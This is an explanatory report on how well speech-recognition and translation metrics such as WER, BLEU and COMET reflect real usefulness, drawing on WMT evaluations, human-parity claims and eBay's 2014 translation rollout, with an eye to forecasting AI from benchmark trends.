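# Capability metrics and real-world usefulness: what machine translation and speech recognition show about forecasting AI from trends

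## What the scores measure, what usefulness means, and the argument from trends

Machine translation turns text in one language into text in another, and automatic speech recognition turns speech into text. Researchers have worked on both since the early decades of computing and have long compared systems on shared tests. The public has used the resulting products for many years.

That history makes the two fields a good place to check a common practice in AI forecasting. People who want to know when AI will change the economy often start from test scores, because every new system gets one and the scores are easy to plot over time. They then treat the curve as a measure of practical importance. It is too early to see whether that works for most AI abilities, but translation and speech recognition already have both scores and practical effects to compare.

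A metric, or score, is a number that a fixed procedure assigns to a system's output on a fixed test. Usefulness is how a system, once in use, affects people's time, money, quality of work, buying and selling, and employment.

### Word error rate

The standard score for speech recognition is the word error rate (WER). A person writes out the correct transcript of a recording. A program then lines up the machine's transcript against it and finds the smallest number of word edits that separate the two. An edit is a substitution (a wrong word), a deletion (a missing word) or an insertion (an extra word). With S, D and I for the three counts and N for the number of words in the correct transcript,

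WER = (S + D + I) / N

*On the Use of Information Retrieval Measures for Speech Recognition Evaluation* (McCowan, Moore and colleagues, 2005) gives an example. The speaker says "The cat sat on the mat at the door" (nine words), and the recogniser returns "She rat the sat the mat at door". Two words are wrong ("she" and "rat"), two are missing ("on" and the last "the"), and one is extra (the "the" before "sat"). The WER is (2 + 2 + 1) / 9, or about 56%. A lower WER is better. Because insertions count as errors, a recogniser that adds many spurious words can exceed 100%.

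Word error rate (WER) gives every edit the same weight. Suppose a speaker says "The patient does not have a fever", which is seven words. If the recogniser writes "A patient" instead of "The patient", the WER is 1/7, or about 14%. If it drops the "not", the WER is also 1/7, even though this error reverses the meaning and the wrong article hardly changes it.

Ellis, Joselowitz and colleagues (2025), in *WER is Unaware*, tested how much this matters in real medical speech. Two clinicians compared correct transcripts of 298 patient utterances with a commercial recogniser's versions, and judged whether the recogniser's errors would have changed their understanding of the patient's condition. WER correlated poorly with their judgments, as did newer scores designed to compare meaning. The sample excluded perfect transcripts and deliberately included some very bad ones, so the study shows that WER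 is a poor guide to which errors are dangerous, but not how often dangerous errors occur. Counting these errors separately is a partial remedy. *Beyond WER* (2026) reports, alongside WER, the percentage of medical conversations in which the transcript reverses the negation of at least one clinical finding, such as "fever" for "no fever".

The same problem occurs outside medicine, in ordinary products. In *How Might We Create Better Benchmarks for Speech Recognition?* (2021), Aksënova, van Esch and colleagues, writing from experience at Google, imagine a voicemail transcriber with a WER of 3% that gets every phone number wrong. A transcriber with a WER of 3.5% and almost no mistakes on phone numbers would be the better product. WER also doesn't measure delay, and they argue that a system with a WER of 1.6% and a delay of 1.25 seconds may well suit users better than one with a WER of 1.5% and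 a delay of 2.5 seconds.

The choice of test matters too. By 2020 the best systems had a WER of 1.4% on LibriSpeech, a widely used set of audiobook recordings. Aksënova and colleagues point out that few products need to transcribe audiobooks, since the text already exists.

How much an error matters depends on what the transcript is for. In dictation every word matters about equally, but in a system that raises an alarm when someone says a keyword, almost no other words matter. McCowan and colleagues cite earlier work in which search over spoken documents worked well despite high error rates, and one experiment in which a system's understanding of speech improved while its WER got significantly worse. So a small improvement in WER might help nobody, as with a fall from 3.5% to 3%, and usefulness can even move in the opposite direction. Large changes are a safer guide. A fall from 50% to 5%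 on a user's own kind of speech would help nearly anyone.

### BLEU

Translation is harder to score, because a sentence usually has many correct translations. Human judges can cope with that, but they are slow and expensive. In 2002 Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM proposed an automatic substitute, BLEU (for "bilingual evaluation understudy"), which became the field's default score. It measures how many short word sequences the machine's translation shares with a human one. The textbook chapter *Machine Translation* describes the ingredients, which fit together like this:

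1. Count the single words in the machine's output that also occur in the human reference, and divide by the number of words in the output. This is the one-word precision. Do the same for sequences of two, three and four words.
2. Clip the counts, so that a sequence earns credit at most as many times as it occurs in the reference. Without clipping, an output of "the the the the" would get a perfect one-word precision against any reference with a "the" in it.
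3. Take the geometric mean of the four precisions, that is, multiply them and take the fourth root. A zero in any one of them makes the whole score zero.
4. Apply a brevity penalty. Precision takes no account of words the machine left out, so very short outputs would do too well. If the output has c words and the reference r, and c is smaller than r, multiply the score by exp(1 − r/c). Otherwise leave it alone.

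In symbols, BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4), where BP is the brevity penalty and p₁ to p₄ are the precisions. Scores range from 0 to 1, and higher is better. People usually multiply them by 100, so 0.35 becomes "35 BLEU".

Suppose the human reference is "the delivery will not arrive before Monday", and two systems produce the outputs below. The last column uses only one-word and two-word sequences to keep the arithmetic short.

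| Machine output | One-word precision | Two-word precision | Short version of BLEU |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the delivery will arrive before Monday | 6/6 | 4/5 | 0.76 |
| your parcel comes on Monday at the earliest | 2/8 | 0/7 | 0 |

All six words of "the delivery will arrive before Monday" appear in the reference, as do four of its five pairs of adjacent words (all but "will arrive"). The geometric mean of these two fractions, 1 and 0.8, is 0.89. The output is one word shorter than the reference, so it incurs a penalty of exp(1 − 7/6), or 0.85, which reduces the score to 0.76. The paraphrase shares only "Monday" and "the" with the reference, and no pair of adjacent words, so it scores zero. Yet the paraphrase is correct, and a customer who read the high-scoring output would wrongly expect the parcel before Monday.

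The example above makes BLEU look slightly worse than it is. Researchers compute BLEU over a whole test set and pool the counts, partly because single sentences often share no four-word sequence with their reference (neither output above does). Over many sentences the unlucky paraphrases tend to even out, provided the systems being compared paraphrase about equally often. *Machine Translation* recommends scores of this type mainly for judging changes to a single system, and warns that they are poor at comparing different kinds of system. A trend line covering two decades compares very different kinds of system, because translation moved in that time from statistical phrase tables to neural networks. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (Saphra, Cho and colleagues, 2023) notes that researchers suspected as early as 2005 that BLEU favoured phrase-based systems.

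People who sold translation software were fairly relaxed about this because they expected little of the score. John Tinsley of Iconic Translation Machines told the trade publication Slator that a one-point difference between two systems is very hard to see in the output, and that only a gap of four or five points is safely meaningful. Andrew Rufener of Omniscien Technologies said that BLEU scores are a very poor guide to how much more productive a translator will become. Newer learned metrics, which are models trained to predict human ratings, penalize paraphrases less, but they also rate the text rather than its usefulness.

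### What counts as usefulness

The gap that Rufener describes concerns what psychologists call construct validity, which Bean and colleagues' *Measuring what Matters* (2025) defines as whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. BLEU may be a valid measure of how closely a translation resembles a human one and still be a weak measure of how useful the translation is to someone. An earlier report by J. R. Galliers and K. Sparck Jones, summarised in the project document *CLARE*, raised the same idea in language technology. It distinguished a language system from its "setup", the system together with its surroundings, and complained that evaluators had paid too little attention to the surroundings.

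That complaint still applies. In *NLG Evaluation*, a review of how researchers test text-generating systems, Reiter (2026) finds very little work on real-world impact, by which he means how using a system changes the outcomes its users care about. His example of why this matters is a study of medical questions. Language models did well when they were given a written description of the case or when another model played the patient. They did much worse with human users, who often explained themselves confusingly.

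For translation and speech recognition, evidence on usefulness comes in five main forms, and each has a hole in it.

- Time saved is the most direct. Researchers record how many seconds per word a professional translator needs to correct a machine's draft, and compare that with translating from scratch. This covers only people who would have done the work anyway. It also leaves open who keeps the saving: if clients cut their rates in step, the translator gains nothing.
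- Trade figures can capture people who would never have hired a translator, such as a shopper reading a foreign seller's page. But they miss everything that has no price, and exports move for many reasons, so a researcher needs some comparison group that did not get the new system.
- Employment and pay show what happens to the people who used to do the task. They are a poor measure of total benefit, since a technology can hurt translators while helping everyone who reads translations. They are also ambiguous, because cheaper translation may lead clients to order more of it.
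- Use (how many people, how often) is easy for a company to count. It does not show that the system helped. Someone may use a free translator only where mistakes are harmless, and callers talk to an automated phone line because they have no choice.
- Controlled trials compare people who have the system with similar people who do not, and measure an outcome such as hours worked or errors made. They are the best evidence of cause and effect. They tend to be short and small, they cannot show what happens when a whole profession adopts a tool, and by the time the results come out there is often a newer version.

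The strength of the evidence also depends on the study design. Reiter lists randomised trials, in which chance decides who gets the system; A/B tests, in which a company shows different versions of a live product to different users; before-and-after studies; and observational studies, in which researchers compare what happened to different people. In the last two, something else may have changed at the same time. Much of the evidence on jobs and trade comes from these weaker designs, because researchers can't randomly choose which countries get machine translation.

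### The argument from trends

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued from trends in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that AI models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. He wrote that expecting this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph". In one grading of the essay's main predictions, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard* (2026), three were on track, one was wrong and four were not yet settled. A more careful version of the argument rests on the time horizons tracked by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that it completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. In an AXRP interview, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons* (2026), METR's David Rein described an "extremely robust" exponential rise over roughly five years.

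Few people write the whole argument out, but to get from a curve to a date for large economic change it needs something like these steps:

1. The score on some test has risen steadily for years.
2. It will go on rising at about the same pace.
3. At some level of the score, the system does the underlying task as well as a person.
4. Machines then do the task.
5. When this has happened to enough tasks, AI is transformative.

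The term "transformative AI" comes from Karnofsky's *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* and means AI that brings about a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution. Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by "Transformative AI"* stresses that this change is far larger than what people usually mean by a "fourth industrial revolution".

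Published scores can test step 1, and it usually passes, but the word "steadily" is ambiguous. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that benchmark scores are not an interval scale, so going from 20 to 30 may not be the same amount of improvement as going from 30 to 40. Saphra and colleagues describe a 2005 talk in which Franz Och of Google showed a translation system's BLEU score climbing in even steps as his team trained it on more text. Each step took twice as much text as the one before, so the steady gain in points was also a steeply diminishing return on data.

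Step 2 is a claim about the future, so we can test it only by checking how old forecasts turned out. A trend can also continue for a task after it ends for one method. Statistical translation improved for about a decade, and then neural networks abruptly replaced it.

Evidence on step 3 comes from claims of human parity, meaning that a system scores as well as people on a stated test under stated conditions. Finding out whether the system also does as well as people outside the test requires trials with ordinary users and ordinary material. METR's own extrapolation depends heavily on whether test results carry over to real use. As *Interpreting the METR Time Horizons Post* quotes it, the extrapolation begins "If these results generalize to real-world software tasks".

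Time savings, trade, jobs and use all bear on step 4, which looks like the least examined part of the argument. It can fail in two ways. A system may match people and still go unused because it lacks a complement, meaning something else that must be in place before the ability is useful, such as surrounding software, legal permission, trust or a second ability. Or machines may take on a great deal of work long before step 3, because for many users the alternative to a mediocre translation is no translation. In that case, a forecaster who waits for human parity will recognize the machines' usefulness too late.

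Translation and speech recognition are only two tasks, so no study of them can test step 5. Such studies can give a sense of how much the economy changed when machines became good at a task that many people did for a living. But the change being forecast is itself vaguely defined. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) finds it far from obvious what a change "comparable to" the industrial revolution would consist of, so two forecasters could agree on every curve and still disagree about whether the change they predicted had happened.

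## Translation scores since 2002 and what their rise meant

Machine translation has improved greatly since 2002, when Papineni and colleagues introduced BLEU. BLEU scores rose too, and for some years they seemed to be a fair measure of progress. They became a poor one as systems changed and improved, and the learned metrics that replaced BLEU are now developing similar problems. A forecaster could have used the scores to see that translation was getting much better, but not to pick the best system in 2025, when they ranked the wrong system first in nearly every language pair.

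### BLEU's first years

The original evidence for BLEU was a high correlation with human ratings across only five translators, three machine systems and two people. Papineni and colleagues had two groups of ten people rate the translators' English versions of Chinese news stories. The correlation was 0.96 for the group that knew both languages and 0.99 for the group that knew only English. But the translators ranged from weak software to competent humans, so almost any sensible measure would have put them in the right order.

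In 2006 Chris Callison-Burch, Miles Osborne and Philipp Koehn published the best-known early critique, *Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research*. A BLEU score does not depend on where in a sentence a matching phrase appears, so one can shuffle the phrases of an output into a huge number of orders, most of them nonsense, without lowering the score. The paper also described a 2005 Arabic–English evaluation in which the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth by BLEU. English speakers with no Arabic had helped produce that entry by choosing among machine-made phrases and tidying up the result. BLEU also badly underrated Systran, a system built from hand-written rules, relative to two statistical systems.

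The three critics still thought BLEU was fine for tracking small changes to one system. We can think of a BLEU score as quality plus an offset for the system's typical wording. Two versions of the same system share an offset, which cancels when we subtract one score from the other. A rule-based system and a statistical one have different offsets, and that difference can be larger than the difference in quality. The offset favored statistical systems because they built their output from phrases in human translations, and BLEU counts matching phrases.

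### The switch to neural systems

In the years before 2018, the best English–German BLEU score rose from 15.7 to 28.3, according to a 2018 paper by Erik Brynjolfsson, Xiang Hui and Meng Liu on eBay's 2014 translation system. Although the score nearly doubled, the translations didn't necessarily become nearly twice as good. The size of the gain is also approximate, because the test texts usually change from year to year.

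Part of the rise came from a change of method. Around 2015 and 2016, neural systems, in which one network reads the whole sentence and then writes the translation word by word, overtook systems that assembled translations from tables of phrases. There is good evidence besides BLEU that this improved quality substantially, at least on easy text. In *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016), Yonghui Wu and colleagues had people compare the new system with the phrase-based one Google then offered the public. On simple, isolated sentences, the neural system made 60% fewer errors on average.

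The Google paper also reported an early case of BLEU rising without a matching improvement in human ratings. The team had trained its English–French system further with BLEU as the target, which raised the score by about one point.

### Why researchers replaced BLEU

If BLEU was this unreliable, it is odd that studies kept finding high correlations with human judgment. Nitika Mathur, Timothy Baldwin and Trevor Cohn gave much of the answer in *Tangled up in BLEU* (2020). A few very bad systems can produce a high correlation by themselves. Here is an invented example with five systems:

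| System | BLEU | Average human rating |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A | 10 | 40 |
| B | 30 | 80 |
| C | 31 | 79 |
| D | 32 | 78 |
| E | 33 | 77 |

The correlation over all five systems is 0.98. Without system A it is −1, because BLEU ranks the four good systems in exactly the wrong order. Mathur and colleagues found milder versions of this effect in real data, where correlations fell, sometimes sharply, when they removed the outliers. The effect matters more as a field matures, because the systems people still want to compare are all good.

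Learned metrics such as COMET, introduced in 2020, addressed BLEU's weaknesses by predicting human ratings from the source text, the machine's translation and usually a human reference. In 2022, the official comparison of metrics at WMT, the field's annual conference and contest, was subtitled "Stop Using BLEU". It found that learned metrics agreed with expert raters much better than BLEU, which ranked near the bottom.

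Replacing older metrics with learned ones creates two problems for anyone plotting a trend. The new scores are on different scales, so they cannot extend the old curve. Learned metrics are also trained on ratings of past systems, so assuming they are accurate on better or different systems is itself an extrapolation.

### The 2018 claim of human parity

In March 2018 Hany Hassan and colleagues at Microsoft published *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation*, which defined parity as no statistically significant difference between raters' scores for a system's translations and their scores for human ones. Bilingual crowd workers rated single sentences from WMT's 2017 news test on a scale from 0 to 100. Microsoft's best system and a new professional translation both averaged about 69. The system significantly outscored the reference translation that came with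 the test.

This definition has an awkward property. Careless or inexpert raters add noise, noise hides differences, and so worse raters make parity easier to reach.

Two teams re-examined Microsoft's published translations within months. In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?* (2018), Samuel Läubli, Rico Sennrich and Martin Volk showed professional translators the machine and human versions side by side and asked which better conveyed the Chinese (adequacy) and which read better in English (fluency). Some translators saw single sentences and others saw whole documents.

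| Raters compared | Judged on | Preferred machine | Tie | Preferred human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single sentences | Adequacy | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Whole documents | Adequacy | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Single sentences | Fluency | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Whole documents | Fluency | 22% | 29% | 50% |

The first row roughly reproduces Microsoft's result, since the machine's lead there is not statistically significant. When the professionals rated whole documents, they significantly preferred the human translation. A system that translates each sentence separately may translate a name differently in neighbouring sentences, or lose track of who "he" is, and a rater who sees only one sentence cannot notice these errors. On fluency, the professionals preferred the human translation even when they rated single sentences.

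In *Attaining the Unattainable?* (2018), Antonio Toral and colleagues reported another problem with the test. About half of the "Chinese" source text had been translated from English for the test. Translated text tends to be simpler than original writing, so it is easier to translate back into English. Toral and colleagues scored translations of the two kinds of text separately, on a scale where higher is better. On text originally written in Chinese, the human translation scored 1.94 and Microsoft's system 1.20. On text that had started as English, the scores were 1.06 and 0.77, a gap too small to be statistically reliable. Professional translators agreed with each other about twice as well as non-experts did (0.25 against 0.13 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), and they saw a wider gap between human and machine.

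So Microsoft's claim held under its own test conditions but failed under conditions closer to what a newspaper reader would want. *Experts, Errors, and Context* (2021) supports the re-tests. Markus Freitag and colleagues had professional translators mark errors in the output of the best systems from WMT's 2020 contest, with the full documents in view. The professionals clearly preferred human translations, and their ranking of the systems differed substantially from the one WMT had obtained from crowd workers. More surprisingly, some learned metrics rated translations more accurately than the crowd workers did.

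### WMT25: 60 systems on hard text

By 2025, evaluators had difficulty finding text hard enough to separate the systems. In *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task*, Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues (2025) evaluated 60 systems, 36 submitted by teams and 24, mostly large language models (LLMs), added by the organisers. For news, speech and social media, they used a model to predict from the source alone how well machines would translate each document, and kept the documents with the lowest predicted quality. For the human evaluation, they kept the half of the material on which the systems' translations differed most. An ordinary user would probably see better translations than these raters did.

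Professional translators rated some languages, such as Estonian and Icelandic, while linguists, researchers and students rated Czech, and a selected paid crowd rated Russian and Ukrainian. For most languages, the raters used error span annotation (ESA), in which they marked each error as minor or major and then scored the passage from 0 to 100. They saw the surrounding document, which addresses the main complaint about the 2018 test.

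Human reference translations reached the top group, meaning the best entry and any others statistically indistinguishable from it in the ratings, in only 6 of 15 language pairs. This is strong evidence that machine translation had improved greatly, but it doesn't show that machines beat good translators in the other nine pairs. The references came from different agencies, and their results varied enormously. The human translation into Icelandic was alone in the top group, 20 points ahead of the best machine, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the one into Serbian was in the fourth group. Machines may well be worse at Icelandic, which has little training text, but some of the spread probably comes from differences among the agencies and raters.

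Speech was the hardest material to translate. Teams received the original recording and an automatic transcript with recognition errors, and raters judged the translations against the video. The best system averaged 77.0 on speech and 94.8 on fiction when translating into Russian. The figures for Chinese were 83.7 and 98.3. The high fiction scores are surprising, and Kocmi and colleagues give two reasons to treat them with caution. They had not filtered the stories for difficulty, and a rater who marks errors may give a high score to prose that is free of mistakes but dull to read.

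The most useful result here is that a system called Shy-hunyuan-MT ranked higher on automatic metrics than with human raters. The organisers first ranked all entries automatically to decide which ones humans would evaluate. For most languages, they averaged five metrics, two of them LLM judges and three of them learned metrics. Shy-hunyuan-MT came first in this ranking in all but one language pair. With human raters, it did considerably worse than the top systems, and its best placing was a statistical tie for first to third in English–Korean. Gemini 2.5 Pro beat the other models in 14 pairs.

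Shy-hunyuan-MT, which has 7 billion parameters, was still a good system and the strongest of the small open models. But its automatic scores overstated its quality, and averaging five metrics did not correct the problem.

### How choosing by a metric inflates the metric

The organisers had warned of this kind of bias when they released the automatic results in *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025). They said the ranking might favour systems that generate many translations and then use a metric to choose among them. Such systems commonly use quality estimation or minimum Bayes risk decoding. In quality estimation, a learned metric scores each candidate against the source alone, and the system outputs the highest-scoring one. In minimum Bayes risk decoding, the system outputs the candidate that is most similar on average to all the others, with similarity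 often measured by a metric. Eleven WMT25 teams reported using minimum Bayes risk decoding and nine mentioned quality estimation. Some teams had even used one of the organisers' own LLM judges as a training reward.

To see why this inflates a score, suppose that a candidate's score M is its true quality Q plus an error E:

M = Q + E

A system that outputs the candidate with the highest M gets one with higher than average Q, but also one with higher than average E. It partly selects good translations and partly selects the metric's mistakes. If Q and E are independent and follow bell curves, then

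(average gain in quality) / (average gain in score) = ρ²

where ρ is the correlation between score and quality among the candidates. Take ρ = 0.5, and let the spread (standard deviation) of quality be 1 point, which makes the spread of the score 2 points. The best of ten draws from a bell curve lies about 1.54 spreads above the average. So picking the best of ten candidates raises the score by about 3.1 points and the quality by about 0.8. Three quarters of the apparent gain is error.

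The measured values of ρ are not encouraging. *In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) compared three learned metrics with human ratings, using the best-rated translation of each of 1,409 paragraphs from WMT25. The correlation was 0.50 for MetricX, 0.17 for xCOMET and 0.07 for CometKiwi. These figures are only a rough guide, because they are correlations across different paragraphs, and choosing among rival translations of one paragraph is a slightly different task. Across all the rated translations, each metric agreed with people about which of two was better only 56–58% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

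The formula is probably too optimistic, because it assumes that the errors follow a regular pattern. Kanojia and colleagues used seven models to produce up to 26 candidate translations of each of 3,277 documents, then used metrics to select among them. A language-identification program flagged 154 of the selected translations as being in the wrong language. In nine of those it mistook Indonesian for Malay, but the rest seem to have been real errors. Of 198 translations meant to be in Kazakh, 54 were in another language, 51 of them in fluent Russian. A person would reject such a translation at once, but a metric that rates fluency and meaning without checking the language may rank it first, and having more candidates makes it more likely that one of them will have this error.

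They added a penalty for the wrong language, which removed the problem, and entered the resulting translations in the 2026 contest. Human ratings then showed a subtler failure. MetricX had rated TranslateGemma, an open model specialised for translation, best of the seven models, but people gave the TranslateGemma translations chosen by the selection procedure an average of 54 out of 100, compared with 79 for those chosen from GPT-5.5 and 81 for those from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Harder documents don't explain the difference, since other systems scored about the same on both sets of documents.

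### WMT26

In response to problems like these, the organisers dropped the preliminary automatic ranking for 2026 and promised human evaluation for every system except obviously broken ones (WMT, 2026). Many language pairs had no human reference translation.

Kanojia and colleagues recomputed the human ratings for 16 language pairs and 44 systems. Translations that people wrote from scratch ranked first. Machine translations that people corrected ranked eighth when every passage counted equally and second when every document did. This arbitrary choice affects the ranking because a spoken document formed a single passage while a software document could contain dozens, so averaging by document gives speech much more weight.

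Automatic scoring gave nearly the opposite result for the human entries. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (2026) describes a new metric under which corrected machine translation had the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, and human translation from scratch ranked mid-table at 13.3. Someone who saw only the FACET ranking would conclude that about a dozen systems had overtaken human translators.

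Machines almost certainly did not get worse between 2025, when humans missed the top group in most language pairs, and 2026, when humans came first. The languages, the instructions to translators and the rating procedure all changed, and in 2026 human entries existed for only six of the 16 pairs. The rating procedure alone makes a large difference. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* (2026) compares several rating procedures on the same systems and finds inconsistent rankings, with machines ahead of the human reference on accuracy. When systems are this close to human translators, "at human level" applies only to a particular test on particular text. Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, averaged 88.6 on the text-only documents in the WMT26 data and 74.7 on those that came with a video or a screenshot.

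Simple scores still work for coarse comparisons. Kanojia and colleagues ranked 30 of the WMT26 systems by chrF, a relative of BLEU that counts shared sequences of characters, and compared the result with the human ranking. About nine in ten pairs of systems were in the same order in both. As with the five invented systems above, this is easy when the systems range from very good to very poor. But chrF can misrank the best systems. GPT-5.5 had the highest chrF score against the team's machine-made references, 23% of which it had written itself, but human raters ranked it only eighth.

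### The Last Translation Benchmark

If the usual tests are nearly saturated and the metrics are unreliable, one response is to collect text that machines clearly fail to translate and to define failure explicitly. *Last Translation Benchmark* (Zouhar, Bafna and colleagues, 2026) did this with 307 contributors. Each contributor submitted a text (or occasionally an image, recording or video), a correct translation, and one or more rules that any correct translation must satisfy. The platform accepted an example only if at least eight of ten machine systems broke a rule and the human translation broke none. A second contributor then checked that the example was fair. The first version, from September 2026, has 3,456 examples in 109 languages.

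One example is the English sentence "The two new nurses share the 100m men's world record." The usual Czech word for a nurse, *sestra*, is feminine, but the nurses here must be men. Google Translate, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Sol all used *sestra*. The rule for this example forbids that word and similar ones. An LLM can check such a rule reliably even if it would have made the mistake itself, which avoids a basic weakness of using LLMs as judges.

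The table shows three of the entries. The ranges in the second column come from using six different LLMs to check the rules. The third column gives scores from a version of COMET that works without a reference translation. The last column gives ratings by fluent speakers, who judged a smaller sample of examples without seeing the rules.

| Translation | Passed every rule | COMET score | Human rating |
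| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Human | 90–100% | 60.4 | 81.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 37–44% | 64.6 | 77.0 |
| Google Translate | 1–4% | 69.8 | 39.4 |

COMET ranked the three in the reverse of the human order, and it scored the human translations below all 29 machine systems in the study. A reference-based version of COMET ranked the human translations first, but they were also the references, so that result means little.

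The way examples were chosen also affects the pass rates. Human translations passed almost by definition, since an example was included only if its human translation passed. Machine translations failed partly because contributors looked for examples that machines got wrong. Zouhar and colleagues say that the benchmark does not estimate how well a typical user's text will be translated. Its pass rate will probably rise steeply over the next few years, but that rise will mostly show that models have stopped making the particular mistakes it collects.

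When the researchers put the rules into the models' instructions, the average pass rate rose from 7% to 90%. Some rules give the answer away, which explains part of the rise, but the result still suggests that the models can usually write the correct translation and fail because they don't detect the trap in the sentence. Asking the models to write their own rules first raised the pass rate only to 13%.

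The human ratings in the table are more direct evidence of usefulness. On text chosen to be hard for machines, fluent speakers who had not seen the rules rated Gemini 3.1 Pro only about four points below the human translator. Once they had seen the rules, the gap grew to 23 points. A reader who knows only the target language is even less likely than those raters to spot a mistranslated word in a fluent sentence. An unnoticed error of this kind may do a lot of harm in a contract, even if it would do none in a restaurant review.

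## eBay's 2014 translation system: a modest quality gain and a large rise in exports

In 2014 eBay replaced the translation software on its shopping site with its own system. Translations got somewhat better, and American sellers' exports to Spanish-speaking Latin America through the site rose by more than a tenth. In *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?*, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2018) treated the switch as a natural experiment, a change that researchers can analyse much like an experiment even though they did not arrange it.

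### What eBay changed

Shoppers in Latin America used eBay's American site, where most listings were in English. When someone searched in Spanish, the site translated the query into English, looked for matching items and showed their titles in Spanish. eBay used Microsoft's Bing Translator for both translations until 2014, when it switched to its own system for queries in May and for titles in July.

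The new system was phrase-based, a type that neural networks overtook about two years later. Guha and Heger's team at eBay trained it partly on human translations of eBay queries, titles and descriptions, and gave it lists of brand names to leave untranslated (*Machine Translation for Global E-Commerce on eBay*, 2014). Without such a list, a system translating from Portuguese may turn the brand REI into "king".

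eBay compared its new system with Bing on the 500 most frequent queries. Three linguists judged whether each translation was correct, and the majority decided. They accepted 91.4% of the new system's translations and 84.4% of Bing's. For example, the new system translated "ropa femenina" as "women's clothing", while Bing produced "clothes female". For English–Spanish translation, the direction used for titles, acceptance rose from 82.4% to 90.2% and BLEU from 41.0 to 45.2. The BLEU gain of about four points is roughly the smallest difference that John Tinsley considered safely meaningful.

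Although acceptance rose by only seven or eight percentage points, the share of queries with a bad translation fell by almost half, from 15.6% to 8.6%. Guha and Heger report that unsuccessful item searches fell by a similar proportion, 45%, but they also link that fall to the new system's speed.

### Measuring the effect on exports

Exports to Latin America might have grown in 2014 anyway, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that got the new system. If exports to Latin America had risen by 25% and exports elsewhere by 8%, the estimated effect of translation would be 17 percentage points. The subtraction removes lasting differences between countries and anything that affects all of them equally, such as Christmas. The estimate is valid only if exports to both groups would have changed at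 the same rate without the new system.

The researchers mainly compared American sellers' eBay exports to Latin American countries with their eBay exports to other countries. This method would overstate the effect if sellers sent goods to Mexico that they would otherwise have sent to China, because exports would rise in one group and fall in the other. The researchers therefore also compared eBay exports to the Latin American countries with total US exports to the same countries. eBay carried only about 1.4% of US exports in the categories it sells, too little to move that total much.

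| Comparison group | Measure | Rise over 6 months | Rise over 12 months |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Other countries, on eBay | Quantity | 17.5% | 20.9% |
| Other countries, on eBay | Dollar value | 13.1% | 17.0% |
| Total US exports to the same countries | Dollar value | 11.8% | 13.3% |

Value rose less than quantity because average prices fell slightly, possibly because more American sellers were now competing for the same buyers.

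The researchers also checked whether the groups had moved in parallel during the year before the switch. They roughly had in the comparison within eBay. The comparison with total exports looks worse because gaps of 10% and 13% appeared seven and eight months before the switch. Those gaps are about as large as the effect the researchers were trying to measure.

The estimated effect was only about 5% in each of the first four months after the switch, too small to distinguish from chance, and then ranged from 15% to 28%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues attribute the delay to sellers, who did not list more items internationally until after the first three months. The monthly estimates average only about 10% over the first six months, relative to the six months before. It is unclear why this is so far below the 17.5% in the table, so I would not put much weight on that exact figure.

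A further check used Brazil as the comparison and estimated a rise of 20% over six months and an implausible 55% over twelve. This check is weak because Guha and Heger list Brazil among the markets where eBay was already using its own translation system in 2014. Translation there should have made the estimated effect smaller, so the large estimate suggests that something unrelated to translation was depressing sales to Brazil.

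### Why the published estimate is 10.9%

The journal version, Brynjolfsson, Hui and Liu (2019), puts the rise in exports at 10.9%. The researchers had changed their main comparison from one between countries to one between items with long and short titles within the same countries. Long titles take more work to read in a foreign language, so better translation should help those items more. As the World Economic Forum's *What eBay tells us about AI, language and trade* (2019) explains, extra advertising should have helped both groups about equally.

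Exports grew by an additional 1.06% for each extra word in a listing's title, according to MIT News' *When machine learning packs an economic punch*. Assuming no effect at zero words, this slope implies the overall figure of 10.9% for a title of about ten words.

The new comparison is also narrower, because it measures only the effect of translating titles better, whereas the old one combined titles and queries. The 17.5% estimate is still in the online appendix to *Does Machine Translation Affect International Trade?* (2019), where the researchers call the comparison between countries complementary because of possible spillovers. So the fall from 17.5% to 10.9% is not simply the correction of an error. The 10.9% estimate is better at ruling out other explanations, but it is further than the 17.5% from measuring the effect of the whole system.

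### Who bought more

The rise was uneven, and the pattern helps to explain it. These estimates come from the comparison between countries over six months.

| | Larger rise | Smaller rise |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Type of item | Varied goods such as clothing and antiques: 18.7% | Standard goods such as phones and books: 12.5% |
| Price | Under $10: 19.3% | $200 or more: 13.4% |
| Buyer's spending in the past year | Under $2,500: 17.6% | $2,500 or more: 11.5% |

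Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain this with search costs, the trouble a shopper takes to find an item and understand what it is. In their model a shopper buys if

w − p > s

where w is the most the shopper would pay, p is the price and s is the search cost due to language. Better translation lowers s. This matters little for a phone, because a model number is the same in every language, and more for an antique that only words can describe. On a cheap item the gap between w and p is usually small, so even a little trouble can prevent the sale. Experienced buyers probably know more English or have found other ways to translate.

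Advertising could explain a general rise in exports but would not obviously produce this pattern across items and buyers. The researchers also looked for a jump in new buyer registrations, which an advertising campaign might have caused, and found none. This second piece of evidence is weak compared with the first, because the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a rise in registrations of about a quarter.

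### Why a modest gain had a large effect

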